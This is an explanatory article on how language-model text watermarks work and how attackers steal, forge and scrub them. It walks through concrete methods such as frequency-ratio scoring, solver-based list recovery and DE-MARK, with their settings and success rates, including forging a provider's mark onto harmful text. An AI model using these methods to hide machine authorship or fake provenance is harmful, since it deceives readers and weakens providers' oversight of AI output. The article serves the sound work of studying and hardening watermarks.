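# Watermark spoofing and stealing in language model outputs

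## How a text watermark works and what attackers want from it

Some AI companies mark the text their language models write with a statistical pattern, called a watermark, that readers do not notice. A detector is a program that uses a secret number, called the key, to test a passage for this pattern and estimate how likely it is that the model helped write it. In watermark stealing, an outsider tries to work out the secret pattern from the model's answers. In watermark spoofing, or forging, an attacker produces text that the detector identifies as watermarked even though the model did not write it in that form. In scrubbing, an attacker rewrites the model's text until the detector no longer recognises the watermark.

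Researchers proposed text watermarks to trace spam, fake news and plagiarism, and to keep machine-written text out of later models' training data. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required AI providers serving its market to mark AI-generated content, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Watermarking AI-generated text is getting easier* reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all adopted text watermarks. Much of the research on stealing and spoofing, however, concerns an earlier and simpler design, the green-list watermark of 2023.

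### How a language model chooses a word

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 of them or more. At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token k has logit l_k, its probability is

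p_k = exp(l_k) / Σ_i exp(l_i),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

A text watermark uses the choices a model makes between plausible next words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". A model would hardly ever continue with "sugary", but "overcast" and "grey" are both reasonable, and a random number determines which one appears. After "2 + 2 =" the model has no real choice, so a watermark can't be added there. Watermarks are therefore weak in code, arithmetic and recited facts, and stronger in essays and stories.

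### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed to tilt the random draw slightly towards certain tokens. Before each new token the system goes through four steps:

1. It feeds the previous h tokens and the secret key into a hash function, which gives a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The quantity h is the context size.
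2. It uses that number to seed a random shuffle of the vocabulary, and puts a fraction γ of the tokens on a green list. The rest are red.
3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token and leaves the red logits alone.
4. It applies softmax and draws the next token as usual.

In the basic version, h is 1, so each preceding token has its own green list for the next token. The list after "cold", for example, is always the same. The experiments commonly use γ = 0.25 or 0.5 and δ = 2.

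The watermark has a larger effect when the model spreads probability over several tokens. Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If the green tokens at some position hold 25% of the probability before the change, they hold 0.25 × 7.4 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 7.4), or about 71%, afterwards. But if a single red token has 99% of the probability, the green tokens share at most 1%, which the change raises to about 7%. The model still chooses the red token at least 93% of the time. The watermark therefore rarely changes the output where only one token is likely, which protects the quality of the text.

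The same paper describes a "hard" version that forbids red tokens. It is easy to analyse, but it would stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack" whenever "Obama" fell on the red list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues offered it only as a proof of concept. It still appears as a target in attack papers, which usually use "KGW" for the whole green-list family.

### Counting green tokens

Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. The detector moves through the text, uses the key and the preceding tokens to rebuild the green list at each position, and counts how many tokens are green. Somebody who writes without any knowledge of the lists will hit a green token about a fraction γ of the time, because the colours have nothing to do with that person's choice of words. The z-score measures how far the actual count lies above this expectation:

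z = (n_green − γL) / √(Lγ(1 − γ))

Here L is the number of tokens and n_green is the number of green tokens. The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of n_green for unmarked text.

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens with γ = 0.25 contains 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. If the detector finds 80, then z = 30/6.1 ≈ 4.9. On the normal approximation, about one unmarked passage in two million would score that high. A provider that tolerates a false positive rate (the share of unmarked texts wrongly flagged) of 1 in 1,000 sets its threshold at z = 3.09, which is about 69 green tokens for this passage.

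A forger who writes 200 tokens of ordinary text starts with about 50 green tokens and needs 19 more, so changing the colour of roughly one token in ten is enough. Someone who wants to remove the watermark from the passage with 80 green tokens has to lower the count by a dozen. Neither needs to know the whole rule, because guessing the colours somewhat better than chance throughout the text can work.

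Genuine marked text usually scores well above the detection threshold. In one test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated passages of about 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, using γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. The passages contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with 100 expected by chance. A threshold of z = 4 caught 98.4% of them. That threshold corresponds to about 128 green tokens and a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. In most of the missed passages, the model had little choice of next token, typically because it was reciting memorised text.

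The formula treats each token as an independent trial, but real text breaks this assumption when phrases recur. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that repeats the name thirty times contains thirty green tokens from one coincidence. The detector can correct for this by counting each such sequence only once. A follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), found that without this correction the detector flagged more unmarked text than the theory predicts. With it, the threshold for a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 settled at the expected 3.09 for longer texts but was closer to 4 for very short ones. It is therefore safer for a provider to calibrate its detector on real unmarked text than to rely on the formula alone.

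Length matters a great deal. If each token is more likely to be green than chance by a factor of 1 + ε, the expected z-score reaches a given threshold after

L = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. With γ = 0.25 and a green share of 30% in place of 25%, ε is 0.2, and a threshold of 3.09 takes about 716 tokens. The follow-up paper uses this relation to argue that a paraphrase which leaves even a slight surplus of green tokens will give itself away in the end. The same arithmetic helps a forger, however. A stolen rule that yields only a small surplus of greens will pass too, provided that the forged text is long enough.

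### The variants that attackers target

The main design choice is what goes into the hash. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (Zhao, Ananth and colleagues, 2023) removes the preceding tokens from it. In the paper's scheme, Unigram, h is 0 and the key alone fixes one green list for every position in every text. This makes the watermark more robust to editing. When h is 1, replacing a token can change both its own colour and that of the next token, whose green list depends on the token before it. With a fixed list, only the replaced token is affected, and the paper proves that Unigram withstands twice as many edits as the basic scheme.

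A single list is also the easiest for an outsider to learn, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. They argued that a meaningful attack would still be surprisingly hard in practice for someone without access to the original, unmarked model, and that a provider could replace the list from time to time. Later work on stealing tested their prediction about attackers.

A scheme can instead use a longer context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 possible contexts when h is 1 and 125 trillion when h is 3. An outsider can never observe more than a small fraction of those 125 trillion, but the longer context also makes the watermark somewhat less robust to editing. How much less depends on how the scheme combines the context tokens. One method adds them up and hashes the sum, so changing any one of them produces a new list. Another hashes each token separately and keeps only the smallest result.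 If an editor then removes two of four context tokens, the token with the smallest hash still has an even chance of surviving, which would leave the list unchanged.

SelfHash builds on this "minimum" method and adds a twist: the candidate token helps to choose its own colour. For each candidate the system

- computes a seed from the smallest hash in the context and the hash of the candidate itself;
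- generates the green list that belongs to this seed;
- colours the candidate green if it appears on that list, and red if it does not.

The system then adds δ to the green candidates and draws a token. Two candidates at the same position can get their colours from different lists. The detector has to rebuild only one list per position, because it already knows which token the model wrote. An outsider can see the tokens but doesn't know which one in the context produced the smallest hash, and much of the scheme's secrecy comes from this uncertainty.

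The recommended version of SelfHash uses three preceding tokens plus the candidate. Its inventors count the candidate and write h = 4. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024), the main attack paper, counts only the preceding tokens and uses h = 3, which matches the definition of context size above. Jovanović and colleagues made SelfHash their main target because researchers regarded it as the representative green-list scheme and the most promising one for text quality and robustness. Earlier work had considered it safe from spoofing.

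SelfHash is also slow because it needs a separate list for every candidate token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues limited the work to the 40 candidates with the highest logits, but speed remains an obstacle. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (2026), a later study of stealing, reports that SelfHash takes more than 300 seconds to generate 200 tokens on a single graphics processor, compared with less than 10 seconds for the basic scheme. The study excludes SelfHash from its experiments as impractical to deploy. The timing comes from one software implementation and an older processor, so a provider with better engineering might narrow the gap.

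Another family of watermarks changes only the source of the randomness used to choose tokens, without favouring any of them. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at OpenAI, proposed the idea in 2022. Anthropic compares it to a game of Monopoly in which the players read their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves seem random to everyone at the table, but a person who knows pi can recognise their source from a record of the game. In a language model, the key and the last few words take the place of pi. Averaged over many contexts, each word comes up as often as the model's own probabilities dictate, so the literature calls such schemes distortion-free. SynthID-Text, the method behind Google's and Anthropic's watermarks, belongs to this family. These schemes have no green-list tokens to count, but the detector still uses the key to compute a score and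 compares it with a threshold, so an attacker can try to learn, forge or erase this pattern too.

### Stealing, spoofing and scrubbing

Stealing is the preparatory attack, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define in *MarkSec* as recovering reusable information about the watermark. This information may be a list of tokens that are probably green, a table of how often each token follows each context, or a second model that imitates the watermarked one. Jovanović and colleagues build a function that scores each token in a given context from 0 to 1 according to the attacker's confidence that it is green. The result is necessarily approximate, and the attacker neither recovers the key nor needs it.

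A stolen rule is useful to an attacker because it supports both forgery and removal. The attacker can forge the watermark by steering a text towards tokens with high scores, or remove it by steering away from them. Before 2024, researchers had discussed stealing only as a route to forgery, and many believed that a scheme could gain protection against removal by accepting more risk of forgery. If one stolen rule supports both attacks, that tradeoff looks much worse for the provider.

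Spoofing makes a positive result less reliable as evidence that the provider's model wrote the text. The z-test rejects only the hypothesis that the writer had no knowledge of the green lists. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 therefore fairly describes the risk for ordinary writers, but it does not apply to a forger, who knows something about the lists. A very high z-score rules out coincidence, but it does not show whether the text came from the provider's model or from another program that has learned to favor the same tokens. No choice of threshold fixes this, because a forger can aim for a higher score.

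An attacker might forge a watermark for several reasons. One is to damage a provider. The attacker uses a model with weak safeguards to write something hateful or dangerous, then adds the provider's watermark so that the provider appears responsible. Another is to incriminate a user, which works only if the watermark encodes the customer's identity, as some research designs do. Anthropic says its own watermark carries no such information. A third is to make the detector worthless. Once many forgeries circulate, a positive result no longer establishes that the model wrote the text, and anyone confronted with text the model did write can claim that someone forged the watermark.

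An attacker can spoof a watermark without first stealing it, by taking a genuine answer from the model and altering a few words to change its meaning. Most of the green tokens remain because the model wrote most of the text. Li and colleagues treat spoofing as "usually downstream of stealing", which describes the methods in their benchmark better than the whole field.

Scrubbing removes the watermark, which makes a negative result weaker evidence that a text did not come from the model. It benefits people who want to use a good model without being detected, such as students handing in essays, sellers of fake reviews, and spammers. An attacker does not need to steal the watermark rule, because any paraphrase replaces some of the tokens that carry the mark. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish direct scrubbing, which only rewrites the text, from scrubbing that uses a stolen rule to target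 the tokens most likely to be green.

One long-standing argument is that scrubbing makes little economic sense. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that an attacker with an unmarked model as good as the marked one would have no reason to use the marked one. An attacker with a weaker model can use it to paraphrase the marked text, but loses some quality. The argument still has force, especially because makers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek have not added watermarks. But it assumes that paraphrasing well takes as much ability as writing the original, which is doubtful because restating a correct solution to a hard problem is much easier than finding it. The argument also does not apply to forgers, who want a particular company's mark and cannot get it elsewhere.

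An attacker needs usable text for both spoofing and scrubbing. A string of green tokens in random order would pass the detector but wouldn't fool a reader. Jovanović and colleagues therefore count a forgery as successful only if it passes a detector set to a false positive rate of at most 1 in 1,000 and GPT-4 rates its quality at least 6.5 out of 10. They count a removal only if the new text is close in meaning to the original, as measured by an automatic similarity score. Li and colleagues also report removal jointly with a quality test, and find that the attack that removes the most watermarks overall is not the one that removes the most while passing the quality test. Success rates from studies with different quality tests, or none, are not directly comparable.

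### What the attacker knows and can reach

In the standard scenario, the attacker is a customer who sends prompts to the watermarked model, receives complete answers, and knows that the answers carry a watermark. The attacker does not have the model's weights or the key, but does have a second language model, which is a modest assumption because many are free to download. Some attacks need more, such as the probabilities that the watermarked model assigned to its top tokens, or the prompt behind a text whose watermark the attacker wants to remove. An attack that relies on the probabilities fails against a provider that withholds them. Li and colleagues set out what each attack needs.

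The attacker also knows how the scheme works, including settings such as γ, δ and h, and lacks only the key. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. The assumption is only slightly generous to the attacker. Google has published the SynthID-Text method, and Anthropic has named it as the basis of its own. An outsider can also measure some settings. The estimator in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) correctly found the context size of three green-list models with 5,000 additional queries to each. The basic estimator did not handle SelfHash, but a more robust version did with about 50,000.

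Anyone who holds the key can forge the watermark at will and can also remove it precisely. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe a paraphraser that subtracts δ from green tokens where the watermark would add it, and keeps a running count so that the finished text contains exactly the share of green tokens expected by chance. The original proposal allowed for a public mode in which anybody could run the detector. This would be convenient for teachers and editors, but it would also show forgers which tokens count as green. A provider that worries about forgery has to keep the key private and check texts for other people.

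One of two conditions that vary between experiments is the attacker's access to the detector. Jovanović and colleagues distinguish an attacker with no access from one who can submit any text and learn whether it counts as watermarked. With access, a forger can write several versions of a text and publish one that passes. They leave aside detectors that return the exact z-score, because an attacker could then work out the watermark's token lists by changing one token at a time and seeing whether the score rises or falls. Even yes-or-no answers reveal some information about the watermark, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues advised providers to watch for customers who submit many small variations of one text.

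Most people currently have no access to detectors for the commercial watermarks. Anthropic promised a public detection service in August 2026, but on 20 November Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, wrote that most people still could not test a text for Claude's mark. OpenAI is giving researchers access first, according to its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Because the detectors are closed, nobody outside Google or Anthropic can currently verify what the two companies say about their watermarks, as *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) points out.

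The other condition is whether the attacker can get unmarked answers from the same model to use as a baseline. If "overcast" follows "cold and" twice as often in marked text as in unmarked text, it is probably green in that context. Its frequency in marked text alone could reflect how often the model uses the word without a watermark. Unmarked answers may come from a collection gathered before the provider switched the watermark on, or from a provider that marks only part of its output. An attacker who has neither source can put the same prompts to their own model and use its answers as the baseline, but may mistake a difference in style between the two models for the watermark. Jovanović and colleagues ran their main experiments under the least favourable combination, with no detector and no unmarked answers from the target.

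## Learning the hidden rule from a model's answers

An attacker can infer the colours of tokens by comparing how often they occur in watermarked and ordinary text. This is hard when several preceding tokens determine the colours, because most of the possible contexts never occur in the attacker's sample.

### Counting pairs of common words

Sadasivan and colleagues demonstrated the idea in 2023 on the basic green-list scheme, in which the preceding token alone determines which tokens are green. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* summarises their method as counting how often pairs of 181 common English words occur. These words make 32,761 ordered pairs, few enough that many recur in a large sample. Someone who knows which pairs are unusually frequent can write sentences that favour them, and the detector will count a surplus of green tokens.

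The demonstration produced a readable passage that passed as watermarked, but a person had to write it by hand. The counts came from a small model that only continues a text, and Jovanović and colleagues found that the approach could not be applied to models tuned to follow instructions. It also did badly in an automatic test. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* reports an AUC between 0.40 and 0.51 for forgeries based on common-word counts, tested on a green-list watermark. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forgery gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen unmarked text, so at 0.5 the forgeries do no better than unmarked text.

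Longer contexts make simple counting impractical. When h is 3, the attacker has to count four-word sequences, and the same 181 words can form more than a billion of them.

### Turning frequencies into scores

Jovanović and colleagues automated the attack and aimed it at SelfHash, the scheme in which three preceding tokens and the candidate itself fix the candidate's colour. Their attacker learns the rule in four steps:

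1. Send the watermarked model many ordinary prompts and keep the answers.
2. Split the answers into tokens and record, for every run of four tokens, which token came fourth and which three came before it.
3. Do the same with unmarked answers to the same prompts. In the main experiments these come from the attacker's own model.
4. For each token in each context, divide its frequency in the marked answers by its frequency in the unmarked ones, and convert the ratio into a score between 0 and 1.

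The attacker's counts don't depend on the order of the three preceding tokens, because SelfHash takes the smallest hash among them, which is the same in any order. Combining the counts for different orders of the same tokens gives the attacker more observations per context.

Write r for the ratio of the two frequencies and c for a cap. The score is

s = min(r, c) / c if r is at least 1, and s = 0 if r is below 1.

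The cap prevents a rare token with a freakishly high ratio from dominating everything else. The main experiments set it at 2. Suppose that the context is "was cold and", and that the attacker has measured these frequencies for four possible next words:

| Next word | Marked answers | Unmarked answers | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 1 |
| grey | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
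| windy | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0 |
| foggy | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4.0 | 1 |

"Overcast" and "foggy" both get the full score, although the ratio for "foggy" is twice as high. "Windy" scores zero because the watermark seems to have made the model less likely to choose it.

The formula's score jumps at a ratio of 1. A word that is equally common in both sets of answers scores 0.5, while one that is slightly rarer in the marked set scores 0. Chance variation in the counts can therefore determine whether a word gets a sizeable push or none. Jovanović and colleagues noted that a more elaborate way of scaling the ratio might improve their results.

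### Filling the gaps with partial contexts

The attacker in the main experiments collected 30,000 answers of at most 800 tokens each, which is at most 24 million tokens in total, while there are 125 trillion possible contexts. Real text uses only a small part of these, but many of the contexts a forger encounters will still be missing from the sample or appear in it only once or twice. The algorithm sets a score to 0 when it has very few observations. In that case, the 0 reflects a lack of evidence, and the token may well be green.

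The attack fills the gaps by exploiting how SelfHash chooses its lists. The seed for a candidate depends on the candidate and on the smallest hash among the four tokens. If "cold" has a smaller hash than its neighbours and the candidate, the neighbours don't affect the colour. The attacker can then pool every context in which "cold" is among the three preceding tokens, which gives far more data than "was cold and" alone.

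The attacker can't compute the hashes, so has to guess which token has the smallest one. The algorithm makes three lists of scores for the whole vocabulary, one given "cold", one given "and", and one given both. If "cold" determines the colours, the list for the pair should resemble the list for "cold" more closely than the list for "and". The algorithm measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is high when two lists have large and small scores in the same places. If one token's list is the closer match in all its comparisons, the algorithm uses that token's scores as the partial-context score.

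Sometimes the candidate itself has the smallest hash. Its colour is then the same in every context, and if it is green, it will be somewhat more common throughout the marked answers. The attack picks this up with an empty-context score, which compares the overall frequency of each token in the two sets of answers. For SelfHash the final score is

s* = (s_full + 0.5 × s_partial + 0.25 × s_empty) / 1.75.

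Suppose the attacker has rarely seen "was cold and", so that "overcast" has a full-context score of 0. If it scores 1 after "cold" and 0.6 over all contexts, then s* = (0 + 0.5 + 0.15) / 1.75, or about 0.37. Without partial contexts, the attacker would have no evidence at this position. For other schemes, the attack drops the parts that don't apply. Unigram, for example, uses one green list for all positions, so the attack needs only the overall frequencies.

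When Jovanović and colleagues removed the partial and empty contexts from the SelfHash attack, its average success rate fell from around 80% to below 50% with the same 30,000 answers.

### Writing with the stolen rule

The attacker now generates text with their own model. At each step, the program adds δ_att × s* to each candidate token's logit, then samples as usual. The main experiments generally set δ_att to 7.5. To remove a watermark, the attacker makes δ_att negative and applies the scores to a paraphraser.

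A score of 1 multiplies a token's odds against unboosted tokens by e^7.5, or about 1,800, and a score of 0.6 by e^4.5, or about 90. The partial evidence for "overcast" in the last example still gives a factor of about 16. If the attacker's model assigns a word a probability of 1% and every other candidate scores 0, a score of 0.37 raises that probability to about 14%, a score of 0.6 to 48% and a score of 1 to 95%. Usually several candidates have scores above zero, so the shifts are smaller.

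The genuine watermark in these experiments used δ = 4, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 55. A forger with a confident score for a token boosts it much more than the provider does. The larger boost makes up for positions where the stolen rule is missing or wrong, but it somewhat degrades the text. Nonsense words still rarely appear, because a word that the attacker's model gives a probability of one in a million stays below 0.2% even with the full boost.

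The program also lowers the logit of any token that would complete a repeated run. The detector counts a repeated run only once, so repeating a favoured phrase lengthens the text without adding green tokens to the count.

A forger can fool the detector even if the stolen rule contains many errors. When γ is 0.25, a text of 450 tokens, the average length in the experiments, would contain about 113 green tokens by chance. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 141, so the forger has to raise the share of green tokens from 25% to just over 31%.

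### How often the forgeries passed

Jovanović and colleagues attacked two instruction-tuned Llama models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The attacker gathered answers to prompts taken from news articles, then wrote forgeries in response to prompts from other collections of 100 examples each. The success rates below count a forgery only if it passes the GPT-4 quality test and a detector set to a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 flags it as watermarked.

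Between 80% and 86% of the SelfHash forgeries succeeded on writing prompts and book reports when Mistral-7B was the attacker's model. The 30,000 queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's January 2024 prices. The attacker pays this once and can then forge as many texts as they like. The results levelled off at around 10,000 queries, so fewer would have worked almost as well.

The same attacker also succeeded against the other green-list schemes. The ranges below cover the two target models.

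| Scheme | Preceding tokens that decide the colour | Success on writing prompts | Success on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | none | 79–80% | 82–85% |
| Basic scheme, red tokens forbidden | 1 | 89–97% | 90–94% |
| Basic scheme, green tokens boosted | 1 | 82–93% | 89–96% |
| SelfHash | up to 3, plus the candidate | 81–86% | 83–87% |
| Sum of three tokens | 3 | 54–77% | 63–77% |

Without the original model, the attacker succeeded against Unigram about four times in five. This contradicts the prediction by Zhao and colleagues that a meaningful attack on their scheme would be surprisingly hard without that model.

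The results on harmful requests bear on a provider's reputation. The 13-billion-parameter Llama refused all of these requests, while Mistral refused 4%. The attacker learned the watermark from harmless answers about the news and applied it to harmful text that the marked model would not have written. The attack succeeded at least as often as on the writing prompts. The stolen rule describes preferences between tokens, most of which are ordinary words that occur in any subject.

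The choice of attacker's model affected the results, but even a small model could forge the watermark. Gemma-7B reached success rates of 87% to 95% on the same SelfHash tests. Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, reached 84% to 87% on three of the four tests and 55% on the other. That 55% didn't change when the researchers cut the detector's false positive rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, which suggests that the failures came from poor writing rather than missing green tokens. Mistral's success rates dropped to between 64% and 79% at the stricter threshold.

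Giving the attacker unmarked answers from the target model made no notable difference, but access to a yes-or-no detector helped a lot. With the detector, an attacker who wrote five versions and kept the best one succeeded on 98% to 100% of the prompts. In another test, the attacker used DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, to restate an existing unmarked text with the watermark. At least 74% of these attempts succeeded against SelfHash and the basic scheme.

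The quality test deserves some scepticism. GPT-4's rating was an average of its marks for style, consistency and accuracy. The test excluded some plainly bad answers, such as a comparison of day trips to Vancouver and Portland that never discussed Portland. But one successful forgery, an email asking the city of Berkeley to refund a boring basketball camp, has a stray fragment about the city's budget after the signature. GPT-4 still gave it 9 out of 10, and its z-score of 9.66 clearly identified it as watermarked. The 80% figure therefore describes texts that are mostly fluent and on topic, though some would need a quick edit to fool a careful reader.

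### What limits the attack

The attack depends on seeing the same context often enough. This is clearest for the sum scheme in the table, where all three preceding tokens affect the green list, so the attacker has to rely on full contexts rather than partial ones. Mistral still forged this watermark more than half the time, but other attacker models did worse. Against the 13-billion-parameter target, Llama2-7B succeeded on 22% to 43% of the prompts, depending on the collection, and Gemma-7B on 39% to 56%.

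A provider can further reduce the data an attacker has on each rule by switching between several keys. In a test on SelfHash, Jovanović and colleagues picked one of up to four keys at random for each answer, so the attacker's 30,000 answers mixed several rules. The attack's success rate remained at about 80% with two keys and fell to between 68% and 73% with four. The researchers suggest that the rules seldom interfere with each other because the evidence for different keys often concerns different phrases.

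Another limit is that the attack is least informative where the model already preferred green tokens. A green-list watermark adds the same δ to every green token, so the attacker needs to sort the candidates into only two classes, but the same boost produces different frequency ratios in different contexts. With δ = 4, a green token becomes about 3.8 times as frequent if the green tokens together held 25% of the probability beforehand. If they held 90%, it becomes only 1.1 times as frequent, because the red tokens had little probability left to lose. With a cap of 2, that token scores 0.55, hardly more than a token with no boost.

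The same arithmetic may explain why a cap of 2 was not the best choice. In later tests on SelfHash, success on writing prompts was 82% with a cap of 2, 90% with a cap of 4, and 76% with a cap of 20. A cap near 4 keeps most of the difference that the watermark can cause at γ = 0.25, while raising it to 20 mainly adds noise. If a watermark favours some tokens more strongly than others, an attacker would also have to estimate by how much, and the capped score discards part of that information.

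The strength of the watermark also matters. The experiments used δ = 4, whereas much of the literature uses 2. At the lower setting, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of 7.4 instead of 55, so the pattern is harder to learn. When Li and colleagues reran the attack with δ = 2 for MarkSec, their benchmark of September 2026, it failed almost completely. They forged 100 texts in each of four settings, with h at 1 or 3 and γ at 0.25 or 0.5. Although their detector was more lenient than the original one, with a target false positive rate of 1%, it accepted at most one forgery in each setting. No forgery passed both the detector and the quality test.

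The difference between 80% and 1% is too large for δ alone to explain. Li and colleagues attacked a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and had it continue web text. Their watermark was also weak, since the detector recognised only 64% to 75% of the genuine watermarked texts in these runs. Their listed settings give the attack a context of three tokens, which leaves less evidence for each context if the watermark uses only one token. No experiment separates these possible causes. The original result shows that forgery is cheap when the watermark is strong and the attacker knows its settings, but it doesn't reliably predict how well forgery works against a weak watermark.

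### Solving for the whole green list at once

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues replaced token-by-token scoring with mixed-integer programming, a standard technique for finding the best solution to a problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Here each token has an unknown that is 1 if the token is green and 0 if it is red. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker collects watermarked and ordinary texts and uses a solver to infer which tokens are on the hidden green list.

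Each text's detection result limits which sets of tokens could be green. If a detector requires 69 green tokens in a text of 200, a watermarked text that passes must contain at least 69, and an ordinary text that fails must contain fewer. One result reveals little about any single token, but thousands together exclude most ways of colouring the vocabulary. A solver can use this evidence from whole texts, whereas a frequency table treats each word separately.

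The number of unknowns limits this approach. A single fixed list over 50,000 tokens has 50,000 unknowns, but if each preceding token has its own list, there are 2.5 billion. The method therefore suits Unigram and similar schemes better than those with long contexts. Li and colleagues treat the recovered list as a removal tool and did not test it for forgery, though a forger could use it by favouring its tokens.

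*Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a different mixed-integer method to estimate the secret key itself. It attacks a distortion-free scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which the finished text is correlated with the key. The solver needs only a few marked samples and tolerates ones that the model has shifted or corrupted. With a good estimate of the key, an attacker can forge watermarked text without a table of favoured tokens. The result applies to that particular scheme, but it shows that a watermark can be stolen even if it has no green list and doesn't change average word frequencies.

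### Asking the model targeted questions

The attacks described so far learn from whatever the model writes. DE-MARK, which Chen, Wu and colleagues first published in 2024, is more active. According to Li and colleagues, the attacker sends the marked model prompts designed to reveal how it treats particular candidate tokens, and estimates from the responses which of them the watermark favours. The attacker may also learn settings such as the size of the boost from these queries.

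Targeted questions reduce the amount of data an attacker needs. Suppose a prompt leaves the model with two equally likely words. If the watermark colours one green and the other red, and δ is 2, the green word becomes 7.4 times as likely as the red word. An attacker who can read the probabilities can see this with a single query, while one who sees only text would have to repeat the query many times. An attacker who waits for the two words to come up naturally might never get a clear comparison.

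In the MarkSec tests with δ = 2, the detector accepted 98% to 100% of the DE-MARK forgeries, but forging often damaged the text. Prometheus, an open language model trained to grade text, compared the quality of each forgery with that of a genuine watermarked answer. Only 47% to 64% of the forgeries both passed the detector and scored at least 3.

To achieve this performance, each run used about 20,000 token queries for 100 forgeries, or 200 per text, and took more than eleven hours, or around seven minutes per text. The attack by Jovanović and colleagues took 9 to 32 minutes for a whole run, not counting the time to collect the answers. Li and colleagues also configured DE-MARK with the correct value of δ. If the attacker must keep querying the marked model for each new text, the cost grows with the number of forgeries, unlike the one-time fee of $42.

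### Choosing the right context while writing

An attacker who doesn't know which preceding tokens the watermark depends on can lose most of the signal. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (April 2026) measured this loss with a watermark that uses only the last token. An attacker who looked at that token alone reached an AUC of 0.997, while one who matched all three preceding tokens reached 0.584 with the same answers, barely above chance. In the scenario of Jovanović and colleagues, the attacker knows the context size and can avoid this mistake.

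The study's own method, Adaptive Stealing, covers every combination of preceding tokens. With three preceding tokens there are eight patterns, because the attacker can either use or ignore each token. For example, one pattern uses only the first token, another uses the first and third, and another ignores all three. The attack builds a separate table of capped-ratio scores for each pattern and, unlike the earlier attack, keeps track of the order of the tokens.

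The choice between the eight tables happens afresh at every word. The program takes the 128 tokens that the attacker's model considers most likely and computes for each table

ω = Σ_T p_w(T | context) × s_T / Σ_T' s_T'.

Here p_w is the frequency of token T after this context in the marked answers, and s_T is its score in the table. The first sum covers the 128 likely tokens and the second the whole vocabulary. A table gets a high value if its scores are concentrated on tokens that the marked model has used in this context and that make sense at this point in the text. The program then boosts tokens according to the table with the highest value. When the division by the total score was left out, the average z-score of the forgeries fell from about 2.7 to less than 0.5.

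The main experiments used 10,000 marked texts, a third of the number in the 2024 attack, and a basic green-list watermark with δ = 2 and γ = 0.5. The attacker wrote 200-token forgeries with Qwen2.5-7B. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector accepted 36% to 48% of them as watermarked, compared with 6% to 19% under the earlier scoring method. On one set of tests, Adaptive Stealing needed 2,000 marked texts to match the earlier method's results with 10,000. Adaptive Stealing took about 1.6 times as long to write a text.

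The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. In the 2026 study, the researchers ran the earlier attack with only its full-context score, because partial contexts lowered its success on the watermarks they chose. But the earlier attack's inventors had designed partial contexts for SelfHash, which the researchers excluded as too slow. The researchers also counted any text that passed the detector as a successful forgery, regardless of its quality. They measured fluency separately, by how predictable the text was to another model, and acknowledged that the boosts do relatively large damage.

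The attacker's vocabulary mattered more than the algorithm. When the attacker used a model from the same family as the target, which splits text into the same tokens, Adaptive Stealing passed the detector 90% to 98% of the time, and even the older method passed 59% to 89% of the time. A different tokenizer splits some words differently, so the attacker's table and the detector's lists no longer cover exactly the same tokens. Forgery can still succeed despite this mismatch, as it did in 2024 when Gemma models forged Llama's stronger watermark. However, the mismatch is more likely to make a forgery fail when the watermark is weak and the texts are short.

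Longer contexts remain an obstacle. The attacker's window covered three tokens, but one watermark's deciding token was four places back. Adaptive Stealing achieved an AUC of only 0.613 against that watermark, compared with 0.886 when the deciding token was three places back. The attacker can widen the window, but each additional token doubles the number of tables and spreads the same answers over more contexts.

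### The access each attack needs

Li and colleagues sort these attacks by the access they require instead of combining them all into one ranking. A method that needs only collected answers faces different obstacles from one that reads the target's probabilities, and a single success rate would hide this. Their comparison includes two methods that they classify as removal tools. In SCTS, by Wu and Chandrasekaran, the attacker queries the model about candidate tokens, maps their colours and replaces the green ones. In B4, by Huang and colleagues, the attacker trains a second model to approximate the watermarked model and uses it to guide a rewrite.

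| Method | Queries the live model as it goes | Uses the prompt | Reads token scores | Tested for forgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer programming | no | no | no | no |
| Jovanović and colleagues | no | no | no | yes |
| B4 | no | yes | no | no |
| SCTS | yes | yes | no | no |
| DE-MARK | yes | yes | yes | yes |

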